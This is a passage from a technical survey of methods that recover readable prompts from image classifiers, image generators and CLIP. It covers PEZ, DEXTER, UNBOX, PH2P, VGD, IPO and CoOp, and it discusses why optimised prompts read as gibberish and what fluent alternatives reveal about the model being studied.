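One of the two printed prompts includes "illustration", "watercolor" and "stargazing", along with "internationalwomensday" and "yokohama". The other includes "anime novels", "paints", "sultanconan" and "npr". A reader can safely connect "watercolor" with the look of the pictures, but "npr" is ambiguous. It could mean the American radio network, or it could be computer-graphics researchers' abbreviation for non-photorealistic rendering, which would fit a set of drawings very well. The prompt works equally well under either reading, so its success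 doesn't show which is right.

*POET* applies the same idea to an image generator, to find the things it repeatedly adds to its pictures that are not in the request. The generator, an openly available model called Flux.1-dev, makes ten pictures from one request. The search starts from the tokens of the request, padded with random tokens to a length of 15. At each of 1,000 steps, it compares the current tokens with two of the ten pictures, chosen at random.

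For the request "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the search returned "considering experienced beard apostle writing". The request doesn't mention a beard or say that the artist is a writer, so these words point to details that Flux added. When the request was for two teddy bears competing in front of a large crowd, the recovered prompt repeated that content with "teddy" and "spectators" and added "stage", "dance" and "handshake".

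A reader can easily see what the ten pictures share. It is less clear which model the individual words describe, because Flux generated the pictures but the words came from CLIP. "Apostle" might reflect something about Flux, or it might be the word CLIP usually matches to old bearded men with manuscripts.

The tool gives the recovered words to a language model, which rewrites the request to vary exactly those features. *POET* reports the average difference between pictures made from the same request, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 1,000 requests. Plain Flux scored 0.24. Rewriting without the recovered words raised this to 0.41, and rewriting with them raised it to 0.48, so the words helped, but most of the improvement came without them.

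When the researchers replaced the search with other ways of summarising the ten pictures, they got less variety. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, reached 0.437. Captioning each picture with BLIP-2 and having a language model summarise the captions reached 0.425. This second method tended to pass on details from single pictures, and one summary was about an Asian woman when only one picture showed one. The search avoids that mistake by averaging over the set. The comparison favours the search somewhat, because the tool later discards rewritten requests whose pictures CLIP still scores close to the recovered prompt, and the search is designed to maximise that score.

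In one study, 28 participants rated pairs of pictures from the tool as more different than pairs from plain Flux, by about 2.3 points out of 7 for game characters and 3.0 for interiors. These ratings support the rewriting but are only indirect evidence about the recovered words.

### What a classifier responds to

An ordinary image classifier takes a picture, not text, and returns a probability for each class. To get words out of one, researchers feed it pictures from an image generator and search for the prompt whose pictures receive the highest probability for a chosen class, such as "bee". The words describe the classifier indirectly, because it receives only the generator's pictures.

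Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) did this with soft tokens in *DiffExplainer*. They backpropagated from the classifier's output through the generator and the text encoder, and adjusted the tokens to raise the probability. The generator started from new random noise at every step, so the tokens had to work for many pictures. They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For CaffeNet, the best tokens for "bee" produced flowers with no bee in them. Those for "dog sled" produced dogs, snow and trees, and those for "flagpole" produced the American flag.

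Findings like these reveal something definite about the classifier, because it gave the flower pictures a high probability of "bee". But a person has to infer them from the pictures, since the tokens are unreadable. Pennisi and colleagues also tried a version that chooses a single real token. For a different classifier, a ResNet-50 variant, it returned "a picture of flower cluster" for the bee class.

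Pennisi and colleagues checked the method against Salient ImageNet, in which people had labelled the features that matter most to a classifier as core (part of the object) or spurious (something that tends to appear with it). For animal classes whose features were all core or all spurious, the method agreed with the labels more than 80% of the time. For classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly what guessing between two options would give. They blame the quality of the human labels, but errors in their method could also explain the drop.

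They also tested the method on a known bias. They trained a classifier to judge age from faces and deliberately tied each age range to one ethnicity, so that everyone in their twenties was East Asian and everyone in their sixties was white. The method's generated pictures clearly showed this bias. This is better evidence than the bee example, although a bias that covers every training image is among the easiest to find.

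### Replacing the soft tokens with words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to produce real words. It uses BERT, a text-only language model that fills in blanks, to complete a sentence such as "a picture of a" followed by several gaps. The search adjusts a soft prompt, a set of continuous numbers that steers BERT's choices, but BERT always fills the gaps with words from its vocabulary.

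One study compared four kinds of prompt on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 pictures for each class and measuring how strongly the pictures activated the classifier.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | All 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions based on DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
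| DEXTER's words | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

DEXTER's words add almost nothing when a classifier relies on the object itself, because the class name already produces the right pictures. They help when the classifier relies on the surroundings. For "dog sled", none of the five features that mattered most to the classifier included a sled, so a prompt that names the sled misses what the classifier relies on. Scores varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of around 30 points, so the averages over 15 classes are only a rough guide.

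DEXTER also writes reports on a classifier's biases, by captioning 50 generated pictures and having a language model summarise the captions. People rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them about the biases beforehand, which makes it easier to approve of a report that mentions those biases. In a more informative check, the researchers added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation rose.

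### UNBOX

DiffExplainer and DEXTER both need access to the classifier's weights. A company that sells access to a classifier usually reveals only its output probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, designed a search that needs nothing else. It starts from "a picture of a random object" and repeats these steps:

1. An image generator draws a picture from the current description.
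2. The classifier returns the probability of the target class.
3. A program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and picks a ready-made instruction, for example to continue with small adjustments or to change the subject.
4. One language-model agent turns the instruction into suggested edits, taking the best earlier descriptions into account. A second agent applies them and keeps the description under about 20 words.
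5. If the probability is above 1%, the program splits the description into words, generates a picture from each word alone and keeps the five words whose pictures score highest.

The search stops when the classifier picks the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics cards, so a full 1,000-step run takes more than four hours for one class.

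UNBOX's fifth step partly solves the problem with PEZ's prompts, where only the whole string has a score, because each surviving word has been scored on its own. The score still depends on the image generator. A picture generated from "snorkel" will probably also contain water, and the classifier might be responding to that.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the system on 30 ImageNet classes, half of them with spurious features. They used two classifiers: ResNet50, which analyses an image by building up from local patterns, and a vision transformer (ViT), which relates all parts of the image to one another. They measured how well the five words matched the class name and real photographs of the class. CLIP-Dissect and WWW are methods that attach words to a network's internal units.

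| Method | Access it needs | Class name: ResNet50 | Class name: ViT | Photographs: ResNet50 | Photographs: ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNBOX | output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| DEXTER | weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| WWW | weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| CLIP-Dissect | weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Random words | none | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

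Random words scored 0.03, or about one in 30, which suggests that the scores are the share of classes correctly identified from the words. If so, UNBOX's words matched the right class name about two times in three for ResNet50 and half the time for ViT, which is a good result for a method with so little access. UNBOX did worse than WWW on photographs for both classifiers. UNBOX's words also matched keywords from captions of the training images, with scores of 0.63 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for ViT.

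The words that don't match the class name are more interesting. In ResNet50, water, waves and sea animals triggered "snorkel" even without a snorkel, and background vegetation triggered "daisy". In ViT, typing scenes triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. Classrooms and notice boards triggered "library", and straight edges on unrelated objects triggered "horizontal bar". Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer supported some of these interpretations.

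Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a biased classifier should lower UNBOX's match with the class names, since a faithful description of its "space bar" class would mention typing instead of a space bar. This makes the scores in the table hard to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the classifier is biased or that the search failed. The researchers found that the search did fail for "howler monkey". The classifier seems to rely on textures and shapes in dense foliage that are hard to put into words, so rewording the description barely changed the probability and gave the search little direction.

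They also tested whether the words could help repair a biased classifier. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds are pictured against water and most landbirds against land. The search started from "a picture of a bird", and a captioning model listed what appeared in each picture that the classifier confidently assigned to a class. "Water" was a leading word for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used CLIP with these words to find training images that break the pattern, such as waterbirds on land, and retrained the classifier with extra weight on the groups it handled worst. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the same retraining method used the true group labels. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, it was 90.0%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training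 and 90.0% with the true group labels.

These gains show that the words pick out the right images, but the words may not have come from the classifier's bias. Image generators normally put ducks on ponds, so captions of generated waterbird pictures would include "water" even if the classifier did not use backgrounds. Running the search on a classifier with no background bias would show how much of the list comes from the generator. DEXTER's face experiment included such a comparison, between a classifier trained on a balanced set of men and women and one trained on a skewed set.

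### Making the words part of the classifier

*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) describes a classifier that consists of a list of phrases for each class and uses no image generator. The classifier computes the CLIP similarity between the image and every phrase, averages the similarities for each class and picks the class with the highest average. Because it scores classes only by these phrases, readers can see in the lists which words it depends on.

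An evolutionary search produces the lists. It keeps a bank of candidate lists, gives a language model several of them in order of performance and prompts it to write a better one. If the new list classifies the training images more accurately, it joins the bank. The language model is never given the class names, so it can't use prior knowledge about a species.

The researchers tested the evolved lists on five families of similar-looking plants, fungi and fish, each with five or six species. The lists classified 50% of images correctly on average, compared with 28% for CLIP with the species names and about 20% for chance. The researchers' own gradient-based token search, which moved gradually from a mixture of tokens towards single ones, reached 25%, and its tokens were much less descriptive. In the five-species families every accuracy is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 test images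 per family, so one image shifts a result by two points. On two sets of pictures of invented objects with invented names, the lists scored 79% and 59%, while the names scored 39% on both.

The lists changed in a sensible way as the search went on. For a shrub called greenleaf manzanita, early lists included "green coloration", but later ones dropped it, since the other manzanitas have green leaves too. One list also exposed a bias in the photographs. Squirreltail, a wild grass, is the only species in its family that commonly grows in dry places, and its list consisted of names of desert plants. The classifier certainly used those names to identify squirreltail, because they were its only description of the species. The obvious guess is that CLIP places photographs of the grass close to the names of desert plants because of dry ground in the background, but the list can't confirm this.

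Other methods also use a language model to write or refine the wording for each class. Jin and colleagues mention one of these, ProAPO, which also uses an evolutionary search. They argue that most existing methods for finding hard prompts cannot learn effectively from more than one labelled image per class.

### Wording for a task

The best wording for a task can depend heavily on the model. Lundqvist and colleagues, working on cowpea flowers, first tried 39 variations on "a flower", changing one feature at a time, and then combined the most successful ones. They ran this search on 500 computer-generated images of plants, then tested the winning prompts on 268 field photographs.

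| Model | Best wording on generated images | Generated images: "a flower" → best | Field photographs: "a flower" → same wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM3 | a single yellow cowpea flower with visible petals, plus a blossom emoji | 0.537 → 0.649 | 0.368 → 0.544 |
| YOLO World | a single yellow cowpea flower with open petals, not a bud, calyx or leaf, plus a bouquet emoji | 0.141 → 0.498 | 0.061 → 0.374 |
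| OWLv2 | a closed bud | 0.002 → 0.471 | 0.001 → 0.350 |
| Grounding DINO | flower | 0.151 → 0.288 | 0.041 → 0.169 |

All four models did better with the right wording, and each had a different best prompt. YOLO World gained from almost every added detail. For Grounding DINO, even the best of the combined prompts, "small flower", scored only 0.208, while a detector trained on labelled photographs of the cowpea flowers scored 0.763. Lundqvist and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier study of wild blueberries, where "small blue sphere" worked best for YOLO World and "smooth blueberry" for Grounding DINO.

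The prompts came from generated images and still worked on real ones, so they reflect something fairly stable about each model and not just quirks of the test pictures. For most of the words, it is unclear what that is. The phrases beginning with "not" helped YOLO World a great deal, and Lundqvist and colleagues conclude that they suppress false detections of buds and leaves. The model might be processing the negation, or the extra plant words might be helping in some other way. A run with the same nouns but no "not" would help distinguish between these explanations.

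The team then moved to cowpea pods and had a small language model adapt the list of features to the new target. SAM3's score on real photographs rose from 0.039 with "a pod" to 0.429 with "a single mottled pea pod, not a leaf, not a stem". A prompt the researchers assembled from the flower results, "a single green cowpea pod with visible peas", scored 0.100. They credit the word "mottled", which they think matches how SAM3's training data described pods. But the two prompts also differ in the name of the plant, the mention of peas and the two exclusions, and any of these could account for part of the gain.

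## Why do optimised prompts read badly, and what happens when they are made fluent?

PEZ's prompts mix useful words with fragments that belong to no language. A captioning model would describe the same pictures in ordinary sentences, so the gibberish must come from the score that the search maximises or from the search method. Researchers have found several ways to remove it, and most use a second model to supply the wording.

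### The argument from Bayes' rule

Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the score. A good prompt for an image generator makes the target image likely, so the search looks for the text T that maximises P(I|T), the probability of image I given that text. Bayes' rule rewrites this as

P(I|T) = P(I) × P(T|I) / P(T).

P(I) is the same for every text, so the best prompt has the highest ratio P(T|I)/P(T). The numerator is the probability of text T given the image, which a captioning model maximises. Dividing by P(T), the probability of the text in general, favours improbable text. Kim and colleagues argue that this is why recovered prompts contain uncommon and awkward wording.

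Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose people would describe a photograph as "a dog on a lawn" one time in 10,000, and this phrase makes up one in 10 million of all captions. The ratio of the first frequency to the second is 1,000. If they would write "terrier lawn woof" one time in 10 million, and it makes up one in 50 billion of all captions, its ratio is 5,000. The second text scores higher, although people are 1,000 times more likely to write the first about this photograph.

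The formula describes an image generator, whereas PEZ maximises CLIP similarity. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) connects the two. CLIP is trained to pick out an image's own caption from a batch of texts. The best possible guess gives each text a probability proportional to P(T|I)/P(T), because a phrase that is common across all images is poor evidence of belonging to this one. CLIP gives each text a probability proportional to exp(s), where s is the cosine similarity divided by the temperature, so the training loss is lowest when exp(s) is proportional to that ratio. A perfectly trained CLIP model would therefore rank texts by the same quantity as in Kim and colleagues' argument, without an image generator.

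### What the argument doesn't explain

Gibberish alone doesn't raise the ratio. Suppose a search adds a random fragment like "kissestc" to "a dog on a lawn". The fragment has nothing to do with the picture, so it makes the text far less probable both in general and for this image, by the same factor, and the ratio stays at 1,000. The ratio rises only when the added words are rare in general but less rare beside pictures like this one.

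The argument explains why a search might return "criticalrole" for a picture of a goblin, since people seldom write that word except about Dungeons & Dragons. It doesn't explain "ptic" and "ldnont", which appear next to "retro", "vw" and "beetle" in a PEZ prompt that Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues print in *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (2023).

If meaningless tokens don't affect the score, the jumbled strings that score well vastly outnumber the sentences that do, and a search that starts from random tokens will almost always end in a jumble. This probably explains some of these fragments. Errors in CLIP's scores could explain others. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its scores for strings that nobody would write are extrapolations, and a search through 10^37 strings will tend to find ones that it scores too highly.

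CLIP also departs from the ideal ratio on ordinary sentences. By the formula, adding a true detail to a description should raise its score, because the detail makes the image more likely. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) points out that the main object's name dominates the similarity, and that the score tends to fall as a description gets longer and more specific. Its method checks each claim in a description by comparing the claim's CLIP score with that of the object's name alone. It accepts claims that score slightly below the name, because the check would otherwise be too strict.

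*EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the random start matters by measuring perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a language model. A perplexity of 100 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as guessing among 100 equally likely ones. The figure depends on the language model used, so it is comparable only within a study. On a set of Flickr photographs, PEZ's prompts had a perplexity of about 15,700. Starting the search from a caption instead of random tokens lowered this to about 2,950, but PEZ still broke up the readable caption, and the fluent prompts from the paper's own method scored 103. The caption start also did not bring the pictures generated from PEZ's prompts closer to the originals by CLIP similarity (0.713 with it, 0.714 without).

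### Word lists and fluency penalties

The simplest remedy is to limit the search to a list of approved words, which guarantees real words but not grammatical prompts. Wen and colleagues did this with the phrase bank from CLIP Interrogator, and image similarity rose slightly on all four of their collections. However, the restricted prompts were about 77 tokens long and the unrestricted ones eight, so length may explain part of the gain.

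A fluency penalty leaves the whole vocabulary open but makes improbable text costly. The search minimises

L = (1 − λ) L_task + λ L_fluency,

where L_task measures errors on the task, L_fluency measures how improbable the prompt is, and λ sets the balance. Wen and colleagues tried this with text-only language models. With λ at 0.003, the task counted about 330 times as much as fluency. PEZ's prompts for judging film reviews reached 88.1% accuracy both with and without the penalty. On four larger models, the prompts found with the penalty did better by between 0.3 and 2.2 points, but the standard errors were as large as 3.8 points.

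So a light penalty does no harm, but it doesn't make prompts much more readable. Wen and colleagues ran 100 searches for prompts that sort news stories, with λ ten times higher. Many of the results were still unreadable, though some made sense, such as "Brian blog" and prompts that included "BBC".

The same penalty is harder to use with CLIP. A text-only language model can compute how probable a prompt is, so its own probabilities can be used to measure fluency. CLIP's text encoder produces an embedding but no next-word probabilities, so any measure of fluency has to come from another model.

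### PH2P

Mahajan and colleagues avoid a second model by taking the score from the image generator itself. Their method, PH2P, adds noise to the target image and has Stable Diffusion predict that noise while a candidate prompt guides it. A prompt that fits the image should make the prediction more accurate, so the search minimises

E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, f(S))‖²,

where ε is the noise, x_t is the image after t steps of added noise, f(S) is the encoded prompt and ε_θ is the generator's prediction. Apart from this score, the loop is much like PEZ's, with a hidden copy of the prompt, and Mahajan and colleagues call it delayed projection.

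PH2P adds a choice of noise levels. Mahajan and colleagues computed the loss of several prompts on a picture that Stable Diffusion had made from a prompt about a cabin on a snowy mountain. At low noise, up to about step 400, "Two dogs playing" had almost as low a loss as the true prompt, because the picture was still clear enough for the generator to predict the noise without help from the words. The losses differed clearly only at higher noise, so PH2P uses steps from 500 upwards. Including the cleaner steps added special characters to the prompts but no new content. PH2P also replaces the usual optimiser with L-BFGS, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature as well as its slope.

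On 500 images from each of two collections, pictures regenerated from PH2P's prompts had a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.77, compared with 0.72 and 0.70 for PEZ. Without the noise restriction, PH2P's score fell to PEZ's level on the first collection, and with a standard optimiser it fell to 0.65. For a skiing picture, PEZ's prompt included "vows skipped glacier corrie", while PH2P returned "alps tux beautiful skiing else S after resort".

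The second prompt is easier to read because it is almost all real words, but it isn't a sentence. Both Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that PH2P's prompts had a higher perplexity than PEZ's on three of their four collections. On pictures, PH2P did better than PEZ on three of Li and colleagues' four collections with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that Mahajan and colleagues used. It did worse on all four in Kim and colleagues' tests with version 2.1. On two newer generators, Mallick and colleagues measured similarities of 0.41 and 0.43 for PH2P on everyday photographs, against 0.70 and 0.73 for plain captions from BLIP.

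### Starting from a caption and decoding back to text

Li and colleagues' own method, EDITOR, gives up searching among tokens and works in three stages:

1. BLIP writes a caption for the target image, and Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns it into embeddings.
2. Gradient descent adjusts those embeddings, usually for 1,000 rounds, to make the generated picture match the target pixel by pixel. The generator starts from the same noise each time.
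3. A separate embedding-to-text model turns the adjusted embeddings into a sentence. It writes a first guess, re-encodes it, compares the result with the target embeddings and revises the guess.

The second stage changes the text encoder's output, whereas PEZ and PH2P change its input. The output already combines information across the whole sentence, so it cannot be turned into text by looking up the nearest tokens. The third stage therefore needs a decoder, trained on 8.8 million pairs of texts and embeddings. Li and colleagues measured how much information each approach loses, and found that the cosine similarity between the optimised embedding and its replacement was only 0.167 with projection to the nearest tokens but 0.737 with the decoder.

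On everyday photographs, EDITOR's regenerated pictures scored 0.796, against 0.745 for PEZ, and its prompts had a perplexity of 81, against 8,838. Much of this advantage comes from starting with a caption written by another model, BLIP. When Li and colleagues started from random embeddings on Flickr photographs, the prompts were still fairly fluent, with a perplexity of 159, but image similarity fell from 0.784 to 0.658. In a separate Flickr test, BLIP's captions alone scored 0.720, and EDITOR raised this to 0.776. The optimisation therefore refines an existing description but does a poor job of producing one from scratch.

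The decoder can also change the content. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original prompt was for a slice of pie, and EDITOR returned a sentence about a piece of cake. In another, two sitting cows became standing cows.

### VGD

Kim and colleagues designed their method, Visually Guided Decoding (VGD), around their own diagnosis. If dividing by P(T) causes the awkward wording, multiplying by P(T) should cure it. VGD looks for the text that maximises

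P_CLIP(I|T) × P_LLM(T)^α,

where CLIP supplies the first factor, a language model such as LLaMA 2 supplies the second, and α is 0.67. The algorithm builds the prompt from left to right:

1. It compares every token in CLIP's vocabulary with the image and takes the best match as the first word.
2. The language model, which has an instruction to write a one-sentence image prompt, proposes its ten most probable next tokens.
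3. The algorithm adds each of these to the text and scores the results with the formula.
4. It keeps the ten best texts and extends each of them by ten tokens, which gives 100 candidates, and again keeps the best ten.
5. It stops when no extension improves the score or when the prompt reaches its maximum length.

VGD computes no gradients and took about 15 seconds per image, compared with 193 seconds for PEZ and over nine hours for PH2P.

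Making prompts fluent also changes what the search looks for. When α is 1, the search maximises P(I|T) × P(T), which equals P(I) × P(T|I) by Bayes' rule. P(I) is fixed for a given image, so the search looks for the most probable caption. When α is 0, it is the original search for the text that makes the image most likely. At 0.67, it is about two-thirds of the way towards captioning. The prompt becomes fluent because the search now favours what people would normally write about such a picture, as well as what identifies it most sharply.

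The main comparison follows Wen and colleagues' test of PEZ, using the same four kinds of picture and measuring image similarity with CLIP. It also uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings in a language model, to measure how close each prompt is to a reference text, such as a person's caption for a photograph.

| Method | Tokens | Web pictures | Everyday photographs | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art | BERTScore, photographs | BERTScore, AI art |
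| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEZ | 16 | 0.538 | 0.687 | 0.622 | 0.743 | 0.795 | 0.777 |
| PH2P | 16 | 0.442 | 0.589 | 0.413 | 0.678 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Plain caption (LLaVA) | 32 | 0.513 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.580 | 0.916 | 0.817 |
| VGD | 32 | 0.493 | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.735 | 0.842 | 0.801 |
| VGD | 64 | 0.511 | 0.678 | 0.514 | 0.753 | 0.823 | 0.794 |
| VGD with LLaVA | 32 | 0.573 | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.769 | 0.854 | 0.813 |

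Fluency lowers image similarity when the language model doesn't receive the image. PEZ beats VGD at 32 tokens on all four collections, and at 64 tokens on all but AI-generated art. VGD does better than PEZ when LLaVA, which does receive the image, proposes the words. The exception is celebrity portraits, where PEZ scores 0.622 and VGD with LLaVA scores 0.546, although Kim and colleagues describe VGD with LLaVA as the best on every collection. Portraits may suit PEZ because ordinary descriptions of faces fit thousands of people, and only an unusual string, such as part of a name, narrows them down. Fluent text should do worse in such cases, according to the Bayes argument.

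The BERTScore columns seem to show that VGD's words describe the pictures better than PEZ's, but another of Kim and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on this. They removed one factor at a time and compared the results on AI-generated art:

| Version | Image similarity | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP and language model | 0.735 | 0.801 |
| CLIP only | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| Language model only | 0.487 | 0.791 |

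The language model wrote its text without scoring it against the picture and still came within 0.01 of the full VGD method on BERTScore. PEZ's prompts of the same length scored 0.768. So text that mostly ignores the image can achieve most of VGD's lead over PEZ on this measure. The image similarities are better evidence that CLIP steers the wording, since they fall by a third without CLIP.

When Kim and colleagues showed people pictures from five methods, 60.5% chose VGD's as the most similar to the original. VGD does less well on crowded scenes, where it misses background objects. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's image encoder, which gives most weight to the main object. They also tested readability by editing single words.

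### Letting a language model write the whole prompt

VGD's language model proposes one token at a time. In other methods, the language model writes complete prompts and receives their scores. *IPO* (Du, Sun and Snoek, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 Turbo this way to find prompts for CLIP classifiers. At each of 100 steps, the language model receives instructions, written descriptions of the training images and the 20 best prompts so far with their accuracy and loss. It writes five new prompts, CLIP classifies the training images with each, and the best join the list. The template "a photo of a" always stays on the list as a reference point. With 16 images per class, the descriptions don't fit into the input, so *IPO* leaves them out.

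They ran the search on half of the classes in each of 11 image collections, then tested the resulting wording on both halves. The table compares the average accuracy, in percent, of IPO, the plain template and two methods that learn unreadable vectors.

| Method | 1 image per class: searched classes | 1 image per class: new classes | 16 images per class: searched classes | 16 images per class: new classes |
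| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain template | 69.3 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp | 72.1 | 66.7 | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| CoPrompt | 70.4 | 70.1 | 84.0 | 77.2 |
| IPO | 71.8 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

The learned vectors fit the classes used in the search better when there are plenty of examples, but IPO's sentences carry over better to new classes. English wording seems to limit overfitting, much as Jin and colleagues found with their English descriptions.

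The winning sentences aren't always descriptions. For EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images that CLIP has to sort by type of land, the search with one image per class returned a template about vehicles. For a forest, the text that CLIP receives begins "Analyze the forest vehicles in the satellite image" and later mentions state-of-the-art algorithms and optimal efficiency. On the new classes in EuroSAT, IPO reached 82.1%, against 64.1% for the plain template. The sentence is fluent and effective, but a reader can't learn from it what CLIP picks out in a picture of a forest.

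PromptEvolver, from Buchnick and colleagues, applies a similar loop to single images. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, looks at the target and writes ten prompts of about 50 words. An image generator draws three pictures from each prompt, and a similarity measure compares them with the target. The method then runs five rounds of an evolutionary search:

1. It picks two parent prompts, favouring those with higher scores.
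2. Qwen3-VL looks at the target image again and merges the parents. It keeps what they agree on and checks the picture where they differ.
3. One time in ten, Qwen3-VL also makes one to three corrections to the new prompt.
4. After ten new prompts, the method scores them and keeps the best ten out of old and new.

On everyday photographs, the version of PromptEvolver guided by CLIP similarity scored 0.83, against 0.73 for both PEZ and VGD, though Buchnick and colleagues warn that these older methods were built for other generators. A simpler baseline, in which Qwen3-VL writes all 60 prompts at once and the best is chosen based on the generator's pictures, scored 0.79. Most of the gain therefore comes from using a capable model that can see the picture, and the search adds a little more. When 94 people made 956 comparisons, PromptEvolver's pictures won 54.5% of them overall but only 43.8% of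 those on celebrity portraits.

Mallick and colleagues saw the same pattern. On everyday photographs regenerated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, prompts from a vision-language model scored 0.763 and VGD's prompts scored 0.713. For reproducing a picture, a good description now works better than most optimised strings.

### Whose words does a fluent prompt contain?

The source of a prompt's words matters as much as their effect when the prompt is used to explain a model. A language model suggests words that are probable given the text so far. When it completes a description of a dog, it will suggest "playing in the park" whether or not the studied model responds to parks. A reader may then mistake what the language model learned about dogs for a finding about CLIP.

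The language model can generate any phrase, but the phrase is kept only if the studied model, CLIP or the generator, gives the resulting text a good score. The language model may therefore only supply a shortlist of readable texts, much as a person might, while the studied model's scores determine which is chosen. Two of Kim and colleagues' results support this view. Removing CLIP cut the image similarity from 0.735 to 0.487, and tests with three different language models produced similar scores.

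The reply is correct about the choice, but that choice is limited to the continuations that the language model proposes. At each step, VGD considers ten continuations of a text, although the language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. If the studied model has learned to recognise dogs by mown grass, VGD can choose "mown turf" only if the language model proposes it.

The language model also influences which word VGD chooses. Suppose the text so far is "a brown dog lying on the", and the language model gives "grass" a probability of 0.5 and "piano" 0.005 (invented figures). Because VGD raises these probabilities to the power 0.67, it chooses "piano" over "grass" only if "piano" makes the image about 22 times as probable by CLIP's measure. That may well happen if the image shows a dog on a piano, but it won't for a faint cue, such as a watermark or a tint that CLIP happens to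 respond to. A person investigating a model's biases most needs to find faint and unexpected cues, and VGD's formula is weighted against them.

Whole-prompt methods have no such formula, but they can also miss unusual details. One of Buchnick and colleagues' photographs shows a man in a tuxedo with his bow tie hanging open. No prompt in any round mentioned that it was open, so the scores could not favour this detail, and the generator drew an ordinary bow tie. Buchnick and colleagues suggest that current models are biased towards the more common state of things. A search that changed tokens at random might have found "untied".

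Checking each claim against the picture, as Mallick and colleagues do, removes details that the language model invented. It doesn't show which details the studied model uses, because a detail may be true of the picture and have no effect on that model's output.

When PEZ returns "campfire" among meaningless fragments, the word is somewhat better evidence about CLIP than it would be in a fluent sentence, because no language model influenced the choice.

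A control run would make fluent prompts more informative. A researcher could run the same language model several times without the studied model's scores and list the words it produces. Words that appear only when the scores are used are more likely to reflect the studied model. Kim and colleagues ran such a control by removing CLIP, but they compared only its average scores with those of the full method, not the words.

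## Can a learned soft prompt be read by translating it into words?

A soft prompt contains no words, so no language model has shaped its phrasing. It also usually fits a task better than a hard prompt, so researchers have tried training a soft prompt and then translating it into words. They have listed the vocabulary word nearest to each learned vector, rewritten the prompt's embedding as a mixture of dictionary words, and had language models describe what the vectors mean.

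### CoOp and the nearest-word list

Most of this work on CLIP starts from CoOp, the soft-prompt method of Zhou and colleagues. CoOp keeps each class name as ordinary text and puts learned vectors in front of it:

prompt for class i = v₁, v₂, …, v_M, name of class i.

With the default of 16 vectors, CoOp learns 8,192 numbers. Training raises the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class. The gradient passes back through the text encoder, but only the vectors change. All classes normally share one set of vectors. Zhou and colleagues also tried a separate set for each class, which worked better on some datasets whose classes look alike.

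CoOp's vectors carry over poorly to new classes, as the comparison with IPO showed. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) identified the problem, and *PRE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured it on satellite photographs. On the satellite classes used in training, CoOp raised accuracy from 56.5% with a handwritten prompt to 91.5%, but on the other classes it lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 54.4%. If the vectors meant only something like "a satellite photo of", they should have helped CLIP with the other classes too. At least part of what they encode must therefore be specific to telling the training classes apart, which a general phrase could not express.

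To see what the vectors contain, Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary word whose embedding is nearest to each. Pham and colleagues did the same for their method, which starts from "a photo of a" and passes the four vectors through a small trainable network before they reach CLIP. The table gives the nearest words for two of the several kinds of network they tried, with the distances in brackets.

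| Images | Recurrent network | Transformer network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | ol (0.56), moves (0.66), wild (0.66), mountain (0.57) | sep (0.52), line (0.63), living (0.49), marked (0.54) |
| Aircraft | can (1.44), independent (1.84), tail (1.80), campaigner (1.00) | nail (0.79), cranl (1.20), mor (0.73), wound (0.81) |
| Flowers | screen (1.11), photoo (1.17), battles (1.41), sey (1.27) | bag (0.71), paint (0.59), pup (0.58), pray (0.85) |
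| Satellite photographs | three (0.50), report (0.56), rain (0.46), pose (0.52) | ma (0.46), kt (0.54), wong (0.47), a non-Latin token (0.47) |

Pham and colleagues find most of these words hard to interpret, as Zhou and colleagues did with CoOp, but they see connections in a few collections. They suggest that the pets prompt emphasises "wild" and "mountain" surroundings, and that the aircraft prompt uses the tail to tell planes apart.

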